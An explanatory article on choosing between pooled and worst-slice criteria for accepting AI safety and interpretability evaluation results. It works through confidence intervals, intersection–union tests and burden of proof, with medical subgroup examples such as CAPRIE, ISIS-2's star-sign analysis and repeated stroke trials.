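# Pooled and worst-slice criteria for accepting interpretability and safety evaluation results

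## The two criteria and the terms needed to compare them

Evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually cover several kinds of task, as do tests of explanations of how these systems work. Under a pooled criterion, a result passes if the average over all kinds of task meets a limit. Under a worst-slice criterion, it passes only if every kind of task meets the limit. Medical researchers face the same choice in subgroup analysis, when they ask whether a drug that works on average also works in old, young or diabetic patients.

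Suppose a developer sends a language model 1,000 harmful requests and requires at least 95% of the responses to be harmless. The requests fall into four families, with the following results (invented for this example).

| Task family | Prompts | Harmless responses | Harmless rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 392 | 98.0% |
| Weapons | 300 | 294 | 98.0% |
| Hate speech | 200 | 192 | 96.0% |
| Stalking | 100 | 92 | 92.0% |
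| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97.0% |

The model passes the pooled criterion by two points but fails the worst-slice criterion because the stalking family is three points below the limit.

### Slices, weights and limits

A slice is a subset of the test data whose examples share stated features, such as all the men, or all the men in Germany (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018, *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*). For a language model, the shared feature may be the task family, the harm category, the language or the prompt template. In medicine, a slice is called a subgroup.

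Some researchers care about slices that do worse than the rest. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for instance, defines error slice discovery as finding parts of the data where the average error exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. This standard differs from a fixed limit, because a slice can do worse than average and still meet the limit. The hate speech family in the table scores 96%, below the average of 97% but above the limit of 95%.

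Some notation makes the two criteria exact. Let there be K slices that do not overlap and that together make up the whole test. Write θ₁ to θ_K for the results in the slices, w₁ to w_K for the weights that the slices carry in the average (none negative, adding up to 1), and δ for the limit. Then:

- the pooled criterion asks whether Σ wₖθₖ ≥ δ, where Σ means the sum over all the slices;
- the worst-slice criterion asks whether min θₖ ≥ δ, where min picks out the lowest of the slice results.

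When each slice is weighted by its share of the prompts, the pooled result in the table is 0.4 × 98 + 0.3 × 98 + 0.2 × 96 + 0.1 × 92 = 97.0. The lowest slice result is 92. For a measure where lower is better, such as the harmful-response rate (the share of prompts for which the model's response is scored as harmful), both inequalities reverse, and the worst slice is the one with the highest rate.

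The pooled result depends on the choice of weights. Weighting the four families equally would lower it to 96.0%, and weighting them by the expected mix of requests after release could move it further. If stalking made up more than 46% of requests and the other three families kept their relative sizes, the pooled result would also drop below 95%.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studies how to train networks that do well on every group in their data. It considers all possible mixtures of the groups and looks for the one with the worst average. That mixture always consists of the worst group alone, because any weight on a better group raises the average. The worst-slice criterion is therefore the pooled criterion under the least favourable weights. A result that passes the worst-slice criterion also passes the pooled criterion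 at the same limit, whatever the weights, but a result can pass the pooled criterion and still fail the worst-slice one.

The worst-slice criterion needs no weights, but its result depends on how the evaluator divides the prompts into slices. If the evaluator had put fraud and stalking into one family of crimes against individuals, that family would have scored 484 out of 500, or 96.8%. The lowest slice would then have been hate speech at 96.0%, and the same 1,000 responses would have passed. The pooled result, weighted by number of prompts, is 97.0% under any grouping.

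### True rates and estimates

The percentages given so far only approximate the model's actual behaviour. The stalking family contains 100 of the countless prompts someone could have written, and a different 100 would probably not have produced exactly 92 harmless responses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The true rate is the average over that population, and the estimate is the average over the questions actually asked. The estimate depends on chance both in which questions are drawn and in how the model responds, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

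An evaluator may also care only about the fixed set of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that universe. Two models may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the American standards institute that published the work. A claim that a model is safe against requests for help with stalking concerns the wider universe of such requests, and from here on θₖ stands for the true rate over that universe.

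The standard error measures roughly how far an estimate tends to lie from the true rate. For pass-or-fail results it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points for the whole table and 2.7 for the stalking family. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals built in this way would contain the true rate. In the example they come out as follows (the formula is an approximation, and a rough one when failures are few):

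| Task family | Observed rate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 98.0% | 0.7 | 96.6% to 99.4% |
| Weapons | 98.0% | 0.8 | 96.4% to 99.6% |
| Hate speech | 96.0% | 1.4 | 93.3% to 98.7% |
| Stalking | 92.0% | 2.7 | 86.7% to 97.3% |
| All | 97.0% | 0.5 | 95.9% to 98.1% |

The interval for stalking extends above 95%, so the data do not rule out that the family's true rate meets the limit. They also do not rule out that the true rate for hate speech, which passed, misses it. Only the pooled interval and the intervals for the two largest families lie entirely on one side of the limit.

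These formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but often they are not. For example, an evaluator may translate one prompt into several languages, and a model that handles the English version badly is likely to handle the French one badly too. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which accounts for the overlap in information between related prompts. On MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, Miller finds that the clustered standard error is 1.9 times the naive one.

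### False acceptance, false rejection, significance and power

Because estimates are noisy, a decision can accept a result whose claim is untrue (a false acceptance) or reject one whose claim is true (a false rejection). Suppose the stalking family passes if at least 95 of its 100 responses are harmless. If the true rate of harmless responses is 96%, the family should pass, but about 21% of samples of 100 will contain six or more harmful responses and lead to a false rejection. If the true rate is 94%, the family should fail, but about 44% of samples will contain five or fewer harmful responses and lead to a false acceptance.

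A significance test limits how often one of the two errors occurs. The tester starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that stands unless the data make it implausible, and decides in advance how often the test may reject it when it is true. This frequency is the significance level, often set at 5% by convention. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the stalking family meets the limit. At a true rate of exactly 95%, nine or more harmful responses would occur in 6.3% of samples and ten or more in 2.8%. At the 5% level, it therefore takes at least ten harmful responses to conclude that the family falls short, and the table shows only eight. The significance level limits false rejections in this case, but would limit false acceptances if the tester assumed that the family falls short until the data show otherwise.

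Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. If the true rate for stalking were 90%, five points under the limit, the test just described would detect the shortfall in about 55% of samples. Power rises with the number of prompts and the size of the effect, so a power figure means little without the effect size.

Miller works through an example of comparing two models by their scores on the same questions. The tester wants to detect a true difference of three percentage points with 80% power at a 5% significance level, and the variance of the difference between the two models' scores from question to question is 1/9. The required number of questions is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, detecting a difference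 half as large would take about 3,900 questions.

### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation measures how often a model behaves acceptably in situations chosen because harm is possible in them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a typical example. The company sent single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and recorded the harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Without product-specific instructions, the model scored 94.67% (±0.73 points), a harmful-response rate of 5.33%. The 94.67% figure is pooled across policy areas and languages, which can also serve as slices, 112 of them if the two are crossed. Anthropic names the areas that account for most of the gap between this model and an earlier one, with illegal substances first, followed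 by disordered eating and targeted violence.

Such a rate depends on the grading and the choice of prompts. Anthropic graded conservatively and flagged many responses that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a comparable measure, the safe completion rate, which is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. OpenAI built that test around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The true rate that such a score estimates applies to similarly difficult conversations, and gives little information about how often an ordinary user will receive a harmful response.

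### What a circuit study claims

In a circuit study, researchers propose that a subset of a network's components, called a circuit, is the mechanism of one behaviour. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. The behaviour is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper claims that 26 attention heads perform most of this task in three steps. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers still use the task as a test case.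 *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single word and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

Researchers test the claim by ablation, which means switching off the heads outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues replaced each such head's output with its average output over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the sentence's grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

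Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is left intact. The measure for this task starts from the logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to each possible next word. Subtracting the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one gives the logit difference, which is positive when the model prefers the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write faithfulness as a percentage:

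faithfulness = (average logit difference of the circuit) / (average logit difference of the full model) × 100

A value of 100% means that the circuit separates the two names as strongly as the full model does, and a negative value means that it scores the wrong name higher. Values can exceed 100% when the ablation removes heads that lower the right name's score relative to the wrong one's. Faithfulness can therefore be too high as well as too low, so a limit for it may need both an upper and a lower bound.

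Wang and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, so their figure of 87% is a pooled result. The prompts came from 15 sentence templates, and in each, the name the model should predict can come first or second in the opening clause. A worst-slice criterion would require the circuit to reach the limit in every template, or in both name orders.

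## Stating the claim and choosing the criterion that tests it

"The model is safe on harmful requests" can mean that its responses are harmless often enough on average, in every family of requests, or in at least one family. In the invented evaluation, 97.0% of responses were harmless overall and 92.0% were harmless on stalking requests, against a minimum of 95%. These results support the claim about the average but not the one about every family. The claims have different null hypotheses, so they need different tests.

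| Claim | Null hypothesis | What must pass |
|---|---|---|
| It works on average for this mix of use | Σ wₖθₖ < δ | The pooled estimate, with stated weights |
| It works in every family | θₖ < δ for at least one k | Every slice |
| It works somewhere | θₖ < δ for every k | One slice, at a stricter significance level |

In each row the null hypothesis is the negation of the claim, so whoever makes the claim has to supply the evidence.

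The third claim is the easiest to establish by chance. A company whose drug failed overall may look for a group of patients who benefited, and a tester may look for any harm category in which a model misbehaves. If a model sits exactly at the limit in four families and the evaluator runs an independent test of each at the 5% level, at least one family will pass in 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of evaluations. With 20 families the figure is 64%. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of families, which gives 1.25% for each of four.

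Statisticians call this kind of procedure a union–intersection test. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* build the two-sided t test this way, from one test for a mean that is too high and another for a mean that is too low. The combined test rejects if either part does, so each half of a 5% test uses a 2.5% level.

### The weights in a claim about the average

A claim about the average is incomplete unless it specifies the weights. Suppose the evaluator wants 95% confidence that the average reaches the limit. The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval lies 1.64 standard errors below the estimate, and the standard error of a weighted average is √(Σ wₖ²SEₖ²), where wₖ is the weight of slice k and SEₖ is its standard error. Weighting the slices by number of prompts gives an estimate of 97.0% and a lower bound of 96.1%. Equal weights reduce the estimate to 96.0% and the bound to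 94.7%, because the small and noisy stalking family makes up a quarter of the average instead of a tenth. The 1,000 responses therefore establish the claim only when the slices are weighted by number of prompts.

The number of prompts in a family often reflects what was easy to write or collect, and may have little to do with how often users make such requests. To support a claim about use, the evaluator should weight the families using usage data or a forecast. The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the results, because weights chosen afterwards can shift the average towards the families in which the model did well. The evaluator should also state whether the claim covers only the prompts in the test or all similar prompts, which Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, respectively.

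Weights can also weaken a rule that appears to protect every slice. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, discuss a criterion by Kearns and colleagues for checking that a model treats all social groups fairly. The criterion multiplies the gap between a group's result and the overall result by the group's share of the population, and requires the product to stay below a limit. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population passes however badly the model performs on it. The smallest groups therefore get the least protection, although they may be the ones the criterion is meant to protect.

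### Testing every slice without a correction

The claim about every family needs no correction for the number of slices tested, even though testing many slices raises the chance of an error. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a report that became a journal article in 1982, considered a buyer who tests a product against several standards, each at level α, and accepts it only if it passes every test. Berger proved that the probability of accepting a product that fails to meet at least one standard is then at most α, however many standards there are.

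The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the claim is false. Then at least one slice, say slice i, truly falls short of the limit.
2. The evaluator accepts the result only if all slices pass, and this can happen only if slice i passes.
3. Slice i passes its own test with probability at most α, so all slices pass together with probability at most α.

The argument holds even if the slices are not independent. The procedure is called an intersection–union test because its null hypothesis is a union (at least one slice falls short) and accepting the result requires an intersection (every slice passes).

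The risk of false acceptance is highest when one slice just misses the limit and all the others are excellent. If the true rate for stalking were just under 95% and the other three families were near 100%, the evaluator would wrongly accept the model in about 5% of evaluations. If hate speech also fell just short, both families would have to pass by luck, which happens in about 0.25% of evaluations when the prompts are independent.

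Berger's example is upholstery fabric. An American industry standard set nine requirements for it, including a breaking strength of at least 50 pounds and a surface that withstands 15,000 cycles of abrasion. Some measurements are continuous, others are counts, and several are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model of all nine would be very hard to build. The buyer does not need one, because each requirement can have its own test. An evaluation that mixes refusal rates, graded scores and pass-or-fail tasks can also test each requirement separately.

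Berger also showed that, under certain conditions, no other test that keeps every acceptance when a measurement improves is better at accepting good products for the same α. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, later constructed more powerful tests for normally distributed data. Where Berger's conditions hold, such a test can reject a model that it would have accepted with a worse score in one family. Few evaluators would want to defend that decision, which is a good reason to keep the simple rule.

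Drug regulators use the same logic for co-primary endpoints, which are outcomes that must all improve before a trial counts as a success. *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* (Huang, Hung and colleagues, 2017) gives Alzheimer's disease as an example. Alzheimer's trials usually measure cognition, daily functioning and a clinician's overall impression, and American and European regulators have recommended two of these as co-primary endpoints. The null hypothesis is that the drug fails to improve at least one endpoint. Each test uses the full significance level α, with no adjustment for multiple testing, but every added endpoint raises the chance of rejecting a good drug.

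Endpoints are different measurements on the same patients, whereas slices are the same measurement on different patients or prompts. The mathematics is identical, but medical regulators treat the two differently. They demand proof on every co-primary endpoint, while for subgroups they usually look for "consistency" with the overall result. Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues (*Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, 2016) reviewed 68 papers on subgroup methods and found no agreed definition of "consistency".

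### Four rules for "every slice must pass"

A requirement that every slice pass can mean at least four things. The table applies each to two families from the example. For the rule about direction, suppose an earlier model is known to have scored 90% in both families, so any score above 90% counts as an improvement.

| Rule for each slice | Hate speech (96.0% of 200) | Stalking (92.0% of 100) | Chance that a slice exactly on the threshold passes |
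|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is above the floor of 95% | Pass | Fail | About 50% |
| The lower confidence bound is above the floor | Fail (93.7%) | Fail (87.6%) | About 5% |
| The estimate is in the right direction | Pass | Pass | About 50% |
| The slice is not significantly below the floor | Pass (upper bound 98.3%) | Pass (upper bound 96.4%) | About 95% |

Two of the four rules accept the model and two reject it. The fraud and weapons families pass under all four. Only the rule based on lower confidence bounds is an intersection–union test with a 5% risk of false acceptance, and hate speech fails only under that rule.

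A rule that only compares each slice's estimate with the floor ignores how noisy the estimate is. A slice whose true value is exactly at the floor passes about half the time, whether it contains 50 prompts or 5,000. More prompts help only by reducing the chance that a slice somewhat below the floor passes or that one somewhat above it fails.

The rule about direction is less strict, because any improvement over the baseline is enough. Huang and colleagues describe a version of it in Japanese guidance on multi-country trials. One of the guidance's two methods is to enrol enough patients in each region to give at least an 80% probability that all the estimated effects will be above zero. Even a drug that works equally well everywhere can have an estimated effect below zero in some region. Tanniou and colleagues cite a calculation for trials with a significant overall benefit that is the same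 in all subgroups. At least one subgroup still appears to be harmed in about 12% of such trials with six subgroups, and in about 27% with 15.

Under the last rule in the table, a slice passes unless the data show that it fails. This moves the burden of proof from the developer who claims the model is safe to anyone who claims it is not. The null hypothesis becomes that every slice meets the floor. The evaluator accepts the model if the test does not reject this hypothesis, even though there may have been too little data to detect a failing slice.

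Himmelreich and colleagues describe the two positions as an optimist's and a pessimist's. The optimist presumes that a model performs well enough for every group until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist presumes that it fails at least one group. Each position yields a score, namely the highest floor c that the model can pass:

- optimist's score = the lowest value of pₖ + 1.64 SEₖ over all slices;
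- pessimist's score = the lowest value of pₖ − 1.64 SEₖ over all slices,

where pₖ is the observed rate in slice k. Stalking determines both scores in the example, which are 96.4% for the optimist and 87.6% for the pessimist. The gap of almost nine points comes from having only 100 prompts in that family.

A small sample makes the optimist's criterion easier to meet. If the developer had sent 250 stalking prompts and again received 92% harmless responses, the upper bound would have been 94.8% and the family would have failed. With ten prompts, the family would pass even if only 80% of the responses were harmless. A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to send fewer prompts to the doubtful families. Under the pessimist's criterion, the developer has a reason to send more, since more prompts narrow the interval and raise the lower bound towards the observed rate.

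Correcting for the number of slices increases this difference. The optimist runs a union–intersection test, so testing many slices at the 5% level will produce some false alarms. The correction widens each interval, which makes the optimist's rule even more lenient. By Berger's argument, the pessimist needs no correction.

Himmelreich and colleagues tested whether the optimist's score discourages data collection. They trained models on growing portions of standard fairness datasets and found that the score tended to rise with the amount of data. This is weak reassurance for a safety evaluation, because the extra data also went into training and could have improved the models. Extra test prompts don't change the model and only make its failures easier to detect.

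The optimist's rule is still sometimes reasonable, for example when a false alarm does more harm than a missed failure and every slice is large enough to reveal a serious shortfall. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest basing the choice on the ethical risks of the model's use. For a safety claim, the pessimist's null hypothesis is the natural default because a missed failure may hurt someone.

### The CAPRIE trial

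Two health agencies that read the same drug trial, CAPRIE, chose differently between these claims. The trial compared clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, with aspirin in 19,185 patients over an average of 1.9 years. About a third had recently had a stroke, a third had recently had a heart attack, and a third had peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries to the arms or legs) that had caused leg pain on walking. The main outcome was the first stroke, heart attack or death from vascular disease. The results below come from *Clopidogrel versus acetylsalicylic acid for the secondary prevention of vascular diseases* (2006), the assessment by Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG).

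| Patients | Yearly rate, clopidogrel | Yearly rate, aspirin | Relative risk reduction (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.32% | 5.83% | 8.7% (0.3% to 16.5%) | 0.043 |
| Stroke | 7.15% | 7.71% | 7.3% (−5.7% to 18.7%) | 0.26 |
| Heart attack | 5.03% | 4.84% | −3.7% (−22.1% to 12.0%) | 0.66 |
| Peripheral arterial disease | 3.71% | 4.86% | 23.8% (8.9% to 36.2%) | 0.0028 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two drugs were equally effective. (Tanniou and colleagues swap the stroke and heart-attack figures.) The investigators had planned the three subgroups in advance, and a test for heterogeneity, meaning a difference in effect between the groups, gave p = 0.042.

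At the 5% level, the trial narrowly supports the claim that clopidogrel is better than aspirin on average. It also supports the claim that clopidogrel is better in at least one group, since the p-value for peripheral arterial disease is 0.0084 even after multiplying by three to correct for the number of subgroups. It does not support the claim that clopidogrel is better in every group. Two groups show no significant benefit, and in one of them the estimate favors aspirin. But the optimist's rule would accept the drug for all three groups, because none of them did significantly worse on clopidogrel than on aspirin.

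In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) relied on the pooled result in *Clopidogrel and modified-release dipyridamole in the prevention of occlusive vascular events* (2005). Its committee acknowledged the heterogeneity but advised against relying heavily on the subgroups, mainly because the trial had too little power to analyse them separately. It accepted a calculation of costs and benefits that applied the whole-trial effects to every group of patients. The committee judged clopidogrel's advantage over aspirin too small and uncertain to justify the cost, so in all three groups it recommended the drug only for patients who could not tolerate aspirin.

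IQWiG accepted an added benefit only for patients with peripheral arterial disease. It argued that the subgroups and their diagnostic criteria had been fixed in advance, that the heterogeneity test was significant, and that the benefit in this group was significant despite the low power. It added that the lower end of the group's interval, 8.9%, was above the average effect of 8.7%. For stroke and heart-attack patients, IQWiG left open whether clopidogrel was slightly better than aspirin, equally good or worse, and stressed that a non-significant result does not prove there is no benefit. In the accompanying press release, *Clopidogrel* (2006), IQWiG announced that there was no evidence of an overall added benefit for patients with vascular disease, even though the pooled result was significant.

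*Inconsistent trial assessments by the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (Hasford, Bramlage and colleagues, 2010) concluded from the disagreement between NICE and IQWiG that subgroup analysis needs common standards. Much of the disagreement, though, was about the burden of proof. NICE presumed that the average effect held in each group unless there was strong evidence against it. IQWiG required separate proof for each group once the heterogeneity test was significant.

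Both arguments have weak points. Low power explains why a real benefit for heart-attack patients might go undetected, but it does not show that they benefit as much as the average patient. IQWiG's comparison of 8.9% with 8.7% is also weak evidence, because the average is uncertain and includes the patients IQWiG compared it with. The p-values for the average benefit and for heterogeneity are almost identical, so a reader who accepts one at the 5% level has little statistical reason to dismiss the other.

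The average effect also depends on whom the trial enrolled. The three groups were about equal in size, and clopidogrel prevented 0.51 events per 100 patients a year. NICE estimated that England and Wales had about 110,000 new strokes, 237,000 heart attacks and 102,000 new diagnoses of peripheral arterial disease each year. Weighting the three differences in yearly rates by those numbers lowers the benefit to about 0.30 events per 100 patients a year, because more than half the weight then goes to heart-attack patients. To know the average benefit for its own patients, a health service needs a figure weighted by how many patients it has in each group.

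Five years later, NICE no longer gave all three groups the same advice. Cheap generic versions of clopidogrel had appeared, and NICE's *Clopidogrel and modified-release dipyridamole for the prevention of occlusive vascular events* (2010) recommended the drug for patients with stroke or peripheral arterial disease, but for heart-attack patients only if they could not take aspirin. The committee had no new trial evidence on heart attacks or peripheral arterial disease, and based the distinction on cost-effectiveness. In the model it used, starting heart-attack patients on clopidogrel cost more than starting them on aspirin and yielded fewer years of healthy life.

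## False subgroup findings in medical trials

Earlier trials gave NICE reason to be reluctant to rely on the CAPRIE subgroups. Some had suggested that a drug worked only in certain kinds of patient, and larger trials had then contradicted them. As an example, statisticians most often cite a subgroup finding that the researchers who reported it never believed.

### Aspirin and star signs

The ISIS-2 trial enrolled 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks in 417 hospitals. Half were randomly assigned to take aspirin for a month and half to take a placebo. In a separate random assignment, half received streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, reported that 804 of the 8,587 patients in the aspirin group died from vascular causes in the first five weeks, compared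 with 1,016 of the 8,600 in the placebo group. Aspirin reduced the odds of vascular death by 23% (95% confidence interval 15% to 30%).

The investigators then divided the patients by star sign.

| Star sign | Deaths, aspirin | Deaths, placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All | 804 | 1,016 |

Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, explains that investigators calculated the effect of aspirin in each of the 12 star signs, then combined the signs with the least promising results, Libra and Gemini. Aspirin appeared useless for patients born under those two signs, but it appeared to halve mortality among Capricorns.

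Chance easily produces such a pattern. If aspirin reduced the odds of death by 23% under every sign, the estimate for a single sign, with about 1,430 patients, would still point towards harm about 7% of the time. At least one of the 12 signs would do so in more than half of such trials. Each sign would also have only about a one-in-three chance of showing a significant benefit, so a rule requiring a significant benefit under every sign would almost certainly have rejected aspirin.

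In the same trial, aspirin seemed not to reduce deaths among patients with diabetes or among those who had already had a heart attack. The statistical evidence that these patients differed from the rest was about as strong as for the star signs, and the investigators did not believe either medical result. Another trial had found weak evidence of the opposite for diabetes. Among patients with an earlier heart attack, aspirin significantly reduced further attacks (38 of 1,454 patients against 66 of 1,483), so it is hard to believe that it had no effect on their survival. Without the star signs for comparison, many readers would probably have accepted the diabetes result, because a medical explanation is easy to think of.

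### Findings that affected treatment

A similar episode had already occurred with streptokinase in an early trial of 368 patients, *The western Washington intravenous streptokinase in acute myocardial infarction randomized trial*, which compared the drug with standard care. Among patients with damage to the front of the heart (anterior infarction), 10.4% died within 14 days on streptokinase and 22.4% without it. Among those with damage to the underside (inferior infarction), 4.0% died on streptokinase and 1.8% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and there were only 29 deaths in the whole trial, but the figures suggested reserving the drug for anterior infarctions.

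A much larger Italian trial, GISSI, seemed to show the same thing. *Effectiveness of intravenous thrombolytic treatment in acute myocardial infarction* (1986) reports that, among 11,712 patients, 10.7% of those given streptokinase died in hospital, compared with 13% of those who were not. The overall benefit was clear but not significant for inferior infarctions, for patients over 65 or for those who arrived more than six hours after the pain began. Among patients treated after nine to twelve hours, the risk of death was 19% higher with streptokinase. Anyone who required a significant benefit in each subgroup before treating it would have withheld the drug from all of these patients.

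ISIS-2 found that streptokinase also helped patients with inferior infarctions and patients who arrived late. It reduced the odds of death by 17% (p = 0.004) in patients treated 5 to 24 hours after the pain began, and by 35% in those treated within four hours. GISSI's subgroup results were therefore partly right, since earlier treatment did help more, but the apparent harm after nine hours was misleading.

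The ISIS-2 group also compared the harm from the two possible mistakes. Giving streptokinase to patients it could not help might cause one or two unnecessary deaths per thousand, while withholding streptokinase and aspirin from patients they could help might lead to about 50 avoidable deaths per thousand. Because the second mistake is so much more harmful, a doctor should treat a doubtful subgroup unless there is good evidence against doing so.

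*A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* traces a two-decade mistake about whether aspirin helps women to a 1978 trial of 585 patients who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief episode with the symptoms of a stroke. Aspirin reduced the risk of stroke or death by 48% among men but showed no significant benefit among women, who numbered only 179. The American drug regulator approved aspirin after such attacks for men only, and did not include women until 1998. In pooled trials of high-risk patients, aspirin significantly reduced vascular events among women as well as men.

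In people without vascular disease, the sex difference seems to be reversed. *Aspirin for Primary Stroke Prevention* describes a trial of 39,876 initially healthy women in which aspirin reduced strokes by 17%. When *Aspirin for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Events* pooled trials of this kind, the stroke rate on aspirin was 14% lower in women and 13% higher in men, and the difference between the sexes was significant (p = 0.01). Preventing a first stroke is a different use of the drug, so these results do not directly refute the 1978 finding. The reversed difference is also a subgroup result, so it deserves the same caution.

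Women and elderly people are often a minority in trials, which makes their estimates noisier. Rothwell (2005), in *Subgroup analysis in randomised controlled trials*, thinks this explains why researchers have so often concluded, usually wrongly, that a treatment does not work in these groups. He cites simulations of trials large enough to detect an overall effect, in which 41% to 66% of subgroups falsely suggested that a working treatment did not work. When the trial showed no overall effect, 7% to 21% of subgroup analyses falsely suggested a benefit. The more common error is therefore to find a failure in one subgroup of a successful trial, and a worst-slice criterion risks the same error.

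### A treatment effect from rolling dice

A few plausible exclusions are enough to produce the opposite error, finding a benefit where there is none. In *The miracle of DICE therapy for acute stroke*, Counsell, Clarke and colleagues (1994) simulated 44 trials of a stroke treatment by rolling coloured dice. Each roll decided whether one "patient" lived or died, so the treatment could not have any effect. The trial that suggested the hypothesis showed complete protection against death. The researchers then combined the trials in several ways, as a reviewer of real trials might.

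| Trials included | Change in odds of death | Standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | −11% | 11 | Not significant |
| Red dice only | +9% | 22 | Not significant |
| Excluding red dice and trials of poor quality | −22% | 13 | 0.09 |
| "Published" trials only | −23% | 13 | 0.07 |
| Only trials by investigators familiar with the treatment | −39% | 17 | 0.02 |

A reviewer could defend most of these choices. The researchers had planned the analysis by colour in advance, reviewers often exclude badly run trials, and doctors may well get better results with a treatment they know. None of these reasons applies to dice rolls, yet the last analysis would count as a discovery at the 5% level. A reader who saw only that analysis could not know how many others had been run.

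### Promising subgroups tested a second time

The most direct way to check a subgroup finding is to run a new trial on only that kind of patient. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) examines five cases where this was done. In each, the first trial was neutral (it found no significant difference overall), but one subgroup seemed to benefit. A second trial then enrolled only patients of that kind. The table gives the odds ratios for a poor outcome in three of the five pairs of trials. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

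| Treatment | First trial | Promising subgroup | Odds ratio in the subgroup (95% interval) | Second trial | Odds ratio in the second trial (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clomethiazole, a sedative | CLASS, 1,360 patients | Most severe strokes, 545 patients | 0.62 (0.43 to 0.88) | CLASS-I, 1,198 patients | 1.23 (0.95 to 1.61) |
| Surgery for bleeding in the brain | STICH, 1,033 patients | Bleeding near the surface, 517 patients | 0.69 (0.47 to 1.01) | STICH-2, 601 patients | 0.86 (0.62 to 1.20) |
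| Glyceryl trinitrate, which widens blood vessels | ENOS, 4,011 patients | Treated within six hours, 271 patients | 0.51 (0.32 to 0.80) | RIGHT-2, 1,149 patients | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.60) |

None of the second trials showed a significant benefit, and for clomethiazole and glyceryl trinitrate the estimates pointed towards harm. The fourth treatment, nerinetide, is meant to protect brain cells. In a trial of 1,105 patients, it seemed to help the 446 who had not received a clot-dissolving drug. Among these patients, 59.3% of those given nerinetide had a good outcome, compared with 49.8% of those given placebo. In a second trial of 850 patients who had not received a clot-dissolving drug, 45.4% had a good outcome on nerinetide and 45.7% on placebo.

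The fifth treatment was piracetam, another drug intended to protect the brain. The first trial had 927 patients, and its investigators had planned to compare treatment within six hours with later treatment. They found no benefit within six hours, but moving the boundary to seven hours produced a promising but non-significant result (p = 0.07). The second trial stopped early because it had little prospect of success. Its results remain unpublished, and the manufacturer did not supply the data when reviewers asked.

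Some of these failures were easy to foresee. The seven-hour boundary and the definition of severity behind CLASS-I both came from the data. The CLASS investigators had planned to use a severity score, but they selected patients for the second trial by a clinical syndrome singled out afterwards. Selection also exaggerates effects, because investigators follow up the subgroup with the best result, and a result is more likely to be the best if chance has inflated it.

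Glyceryl trinitrate is the most troubling case because several kinds of evidence supported the subgroup finding. The ENOS investigators had defined the subgroup in advance, and the benefit of treatment within six hours was statistically significant. Animal experiments, a small ambulance trial and a pooled analysis of five trials also supported early treatment. But the ENOS investigators had tested 15 subgroup variables, and Bath and colleagues calculate a 54% chance that at least one of 15 such tests is significant when no real differences exist. The drug may also have a different effect when given very early. Ambulance crews in RIGHT-2 gave it soon after the stroke began, when it may worsen bleeding in the brain.

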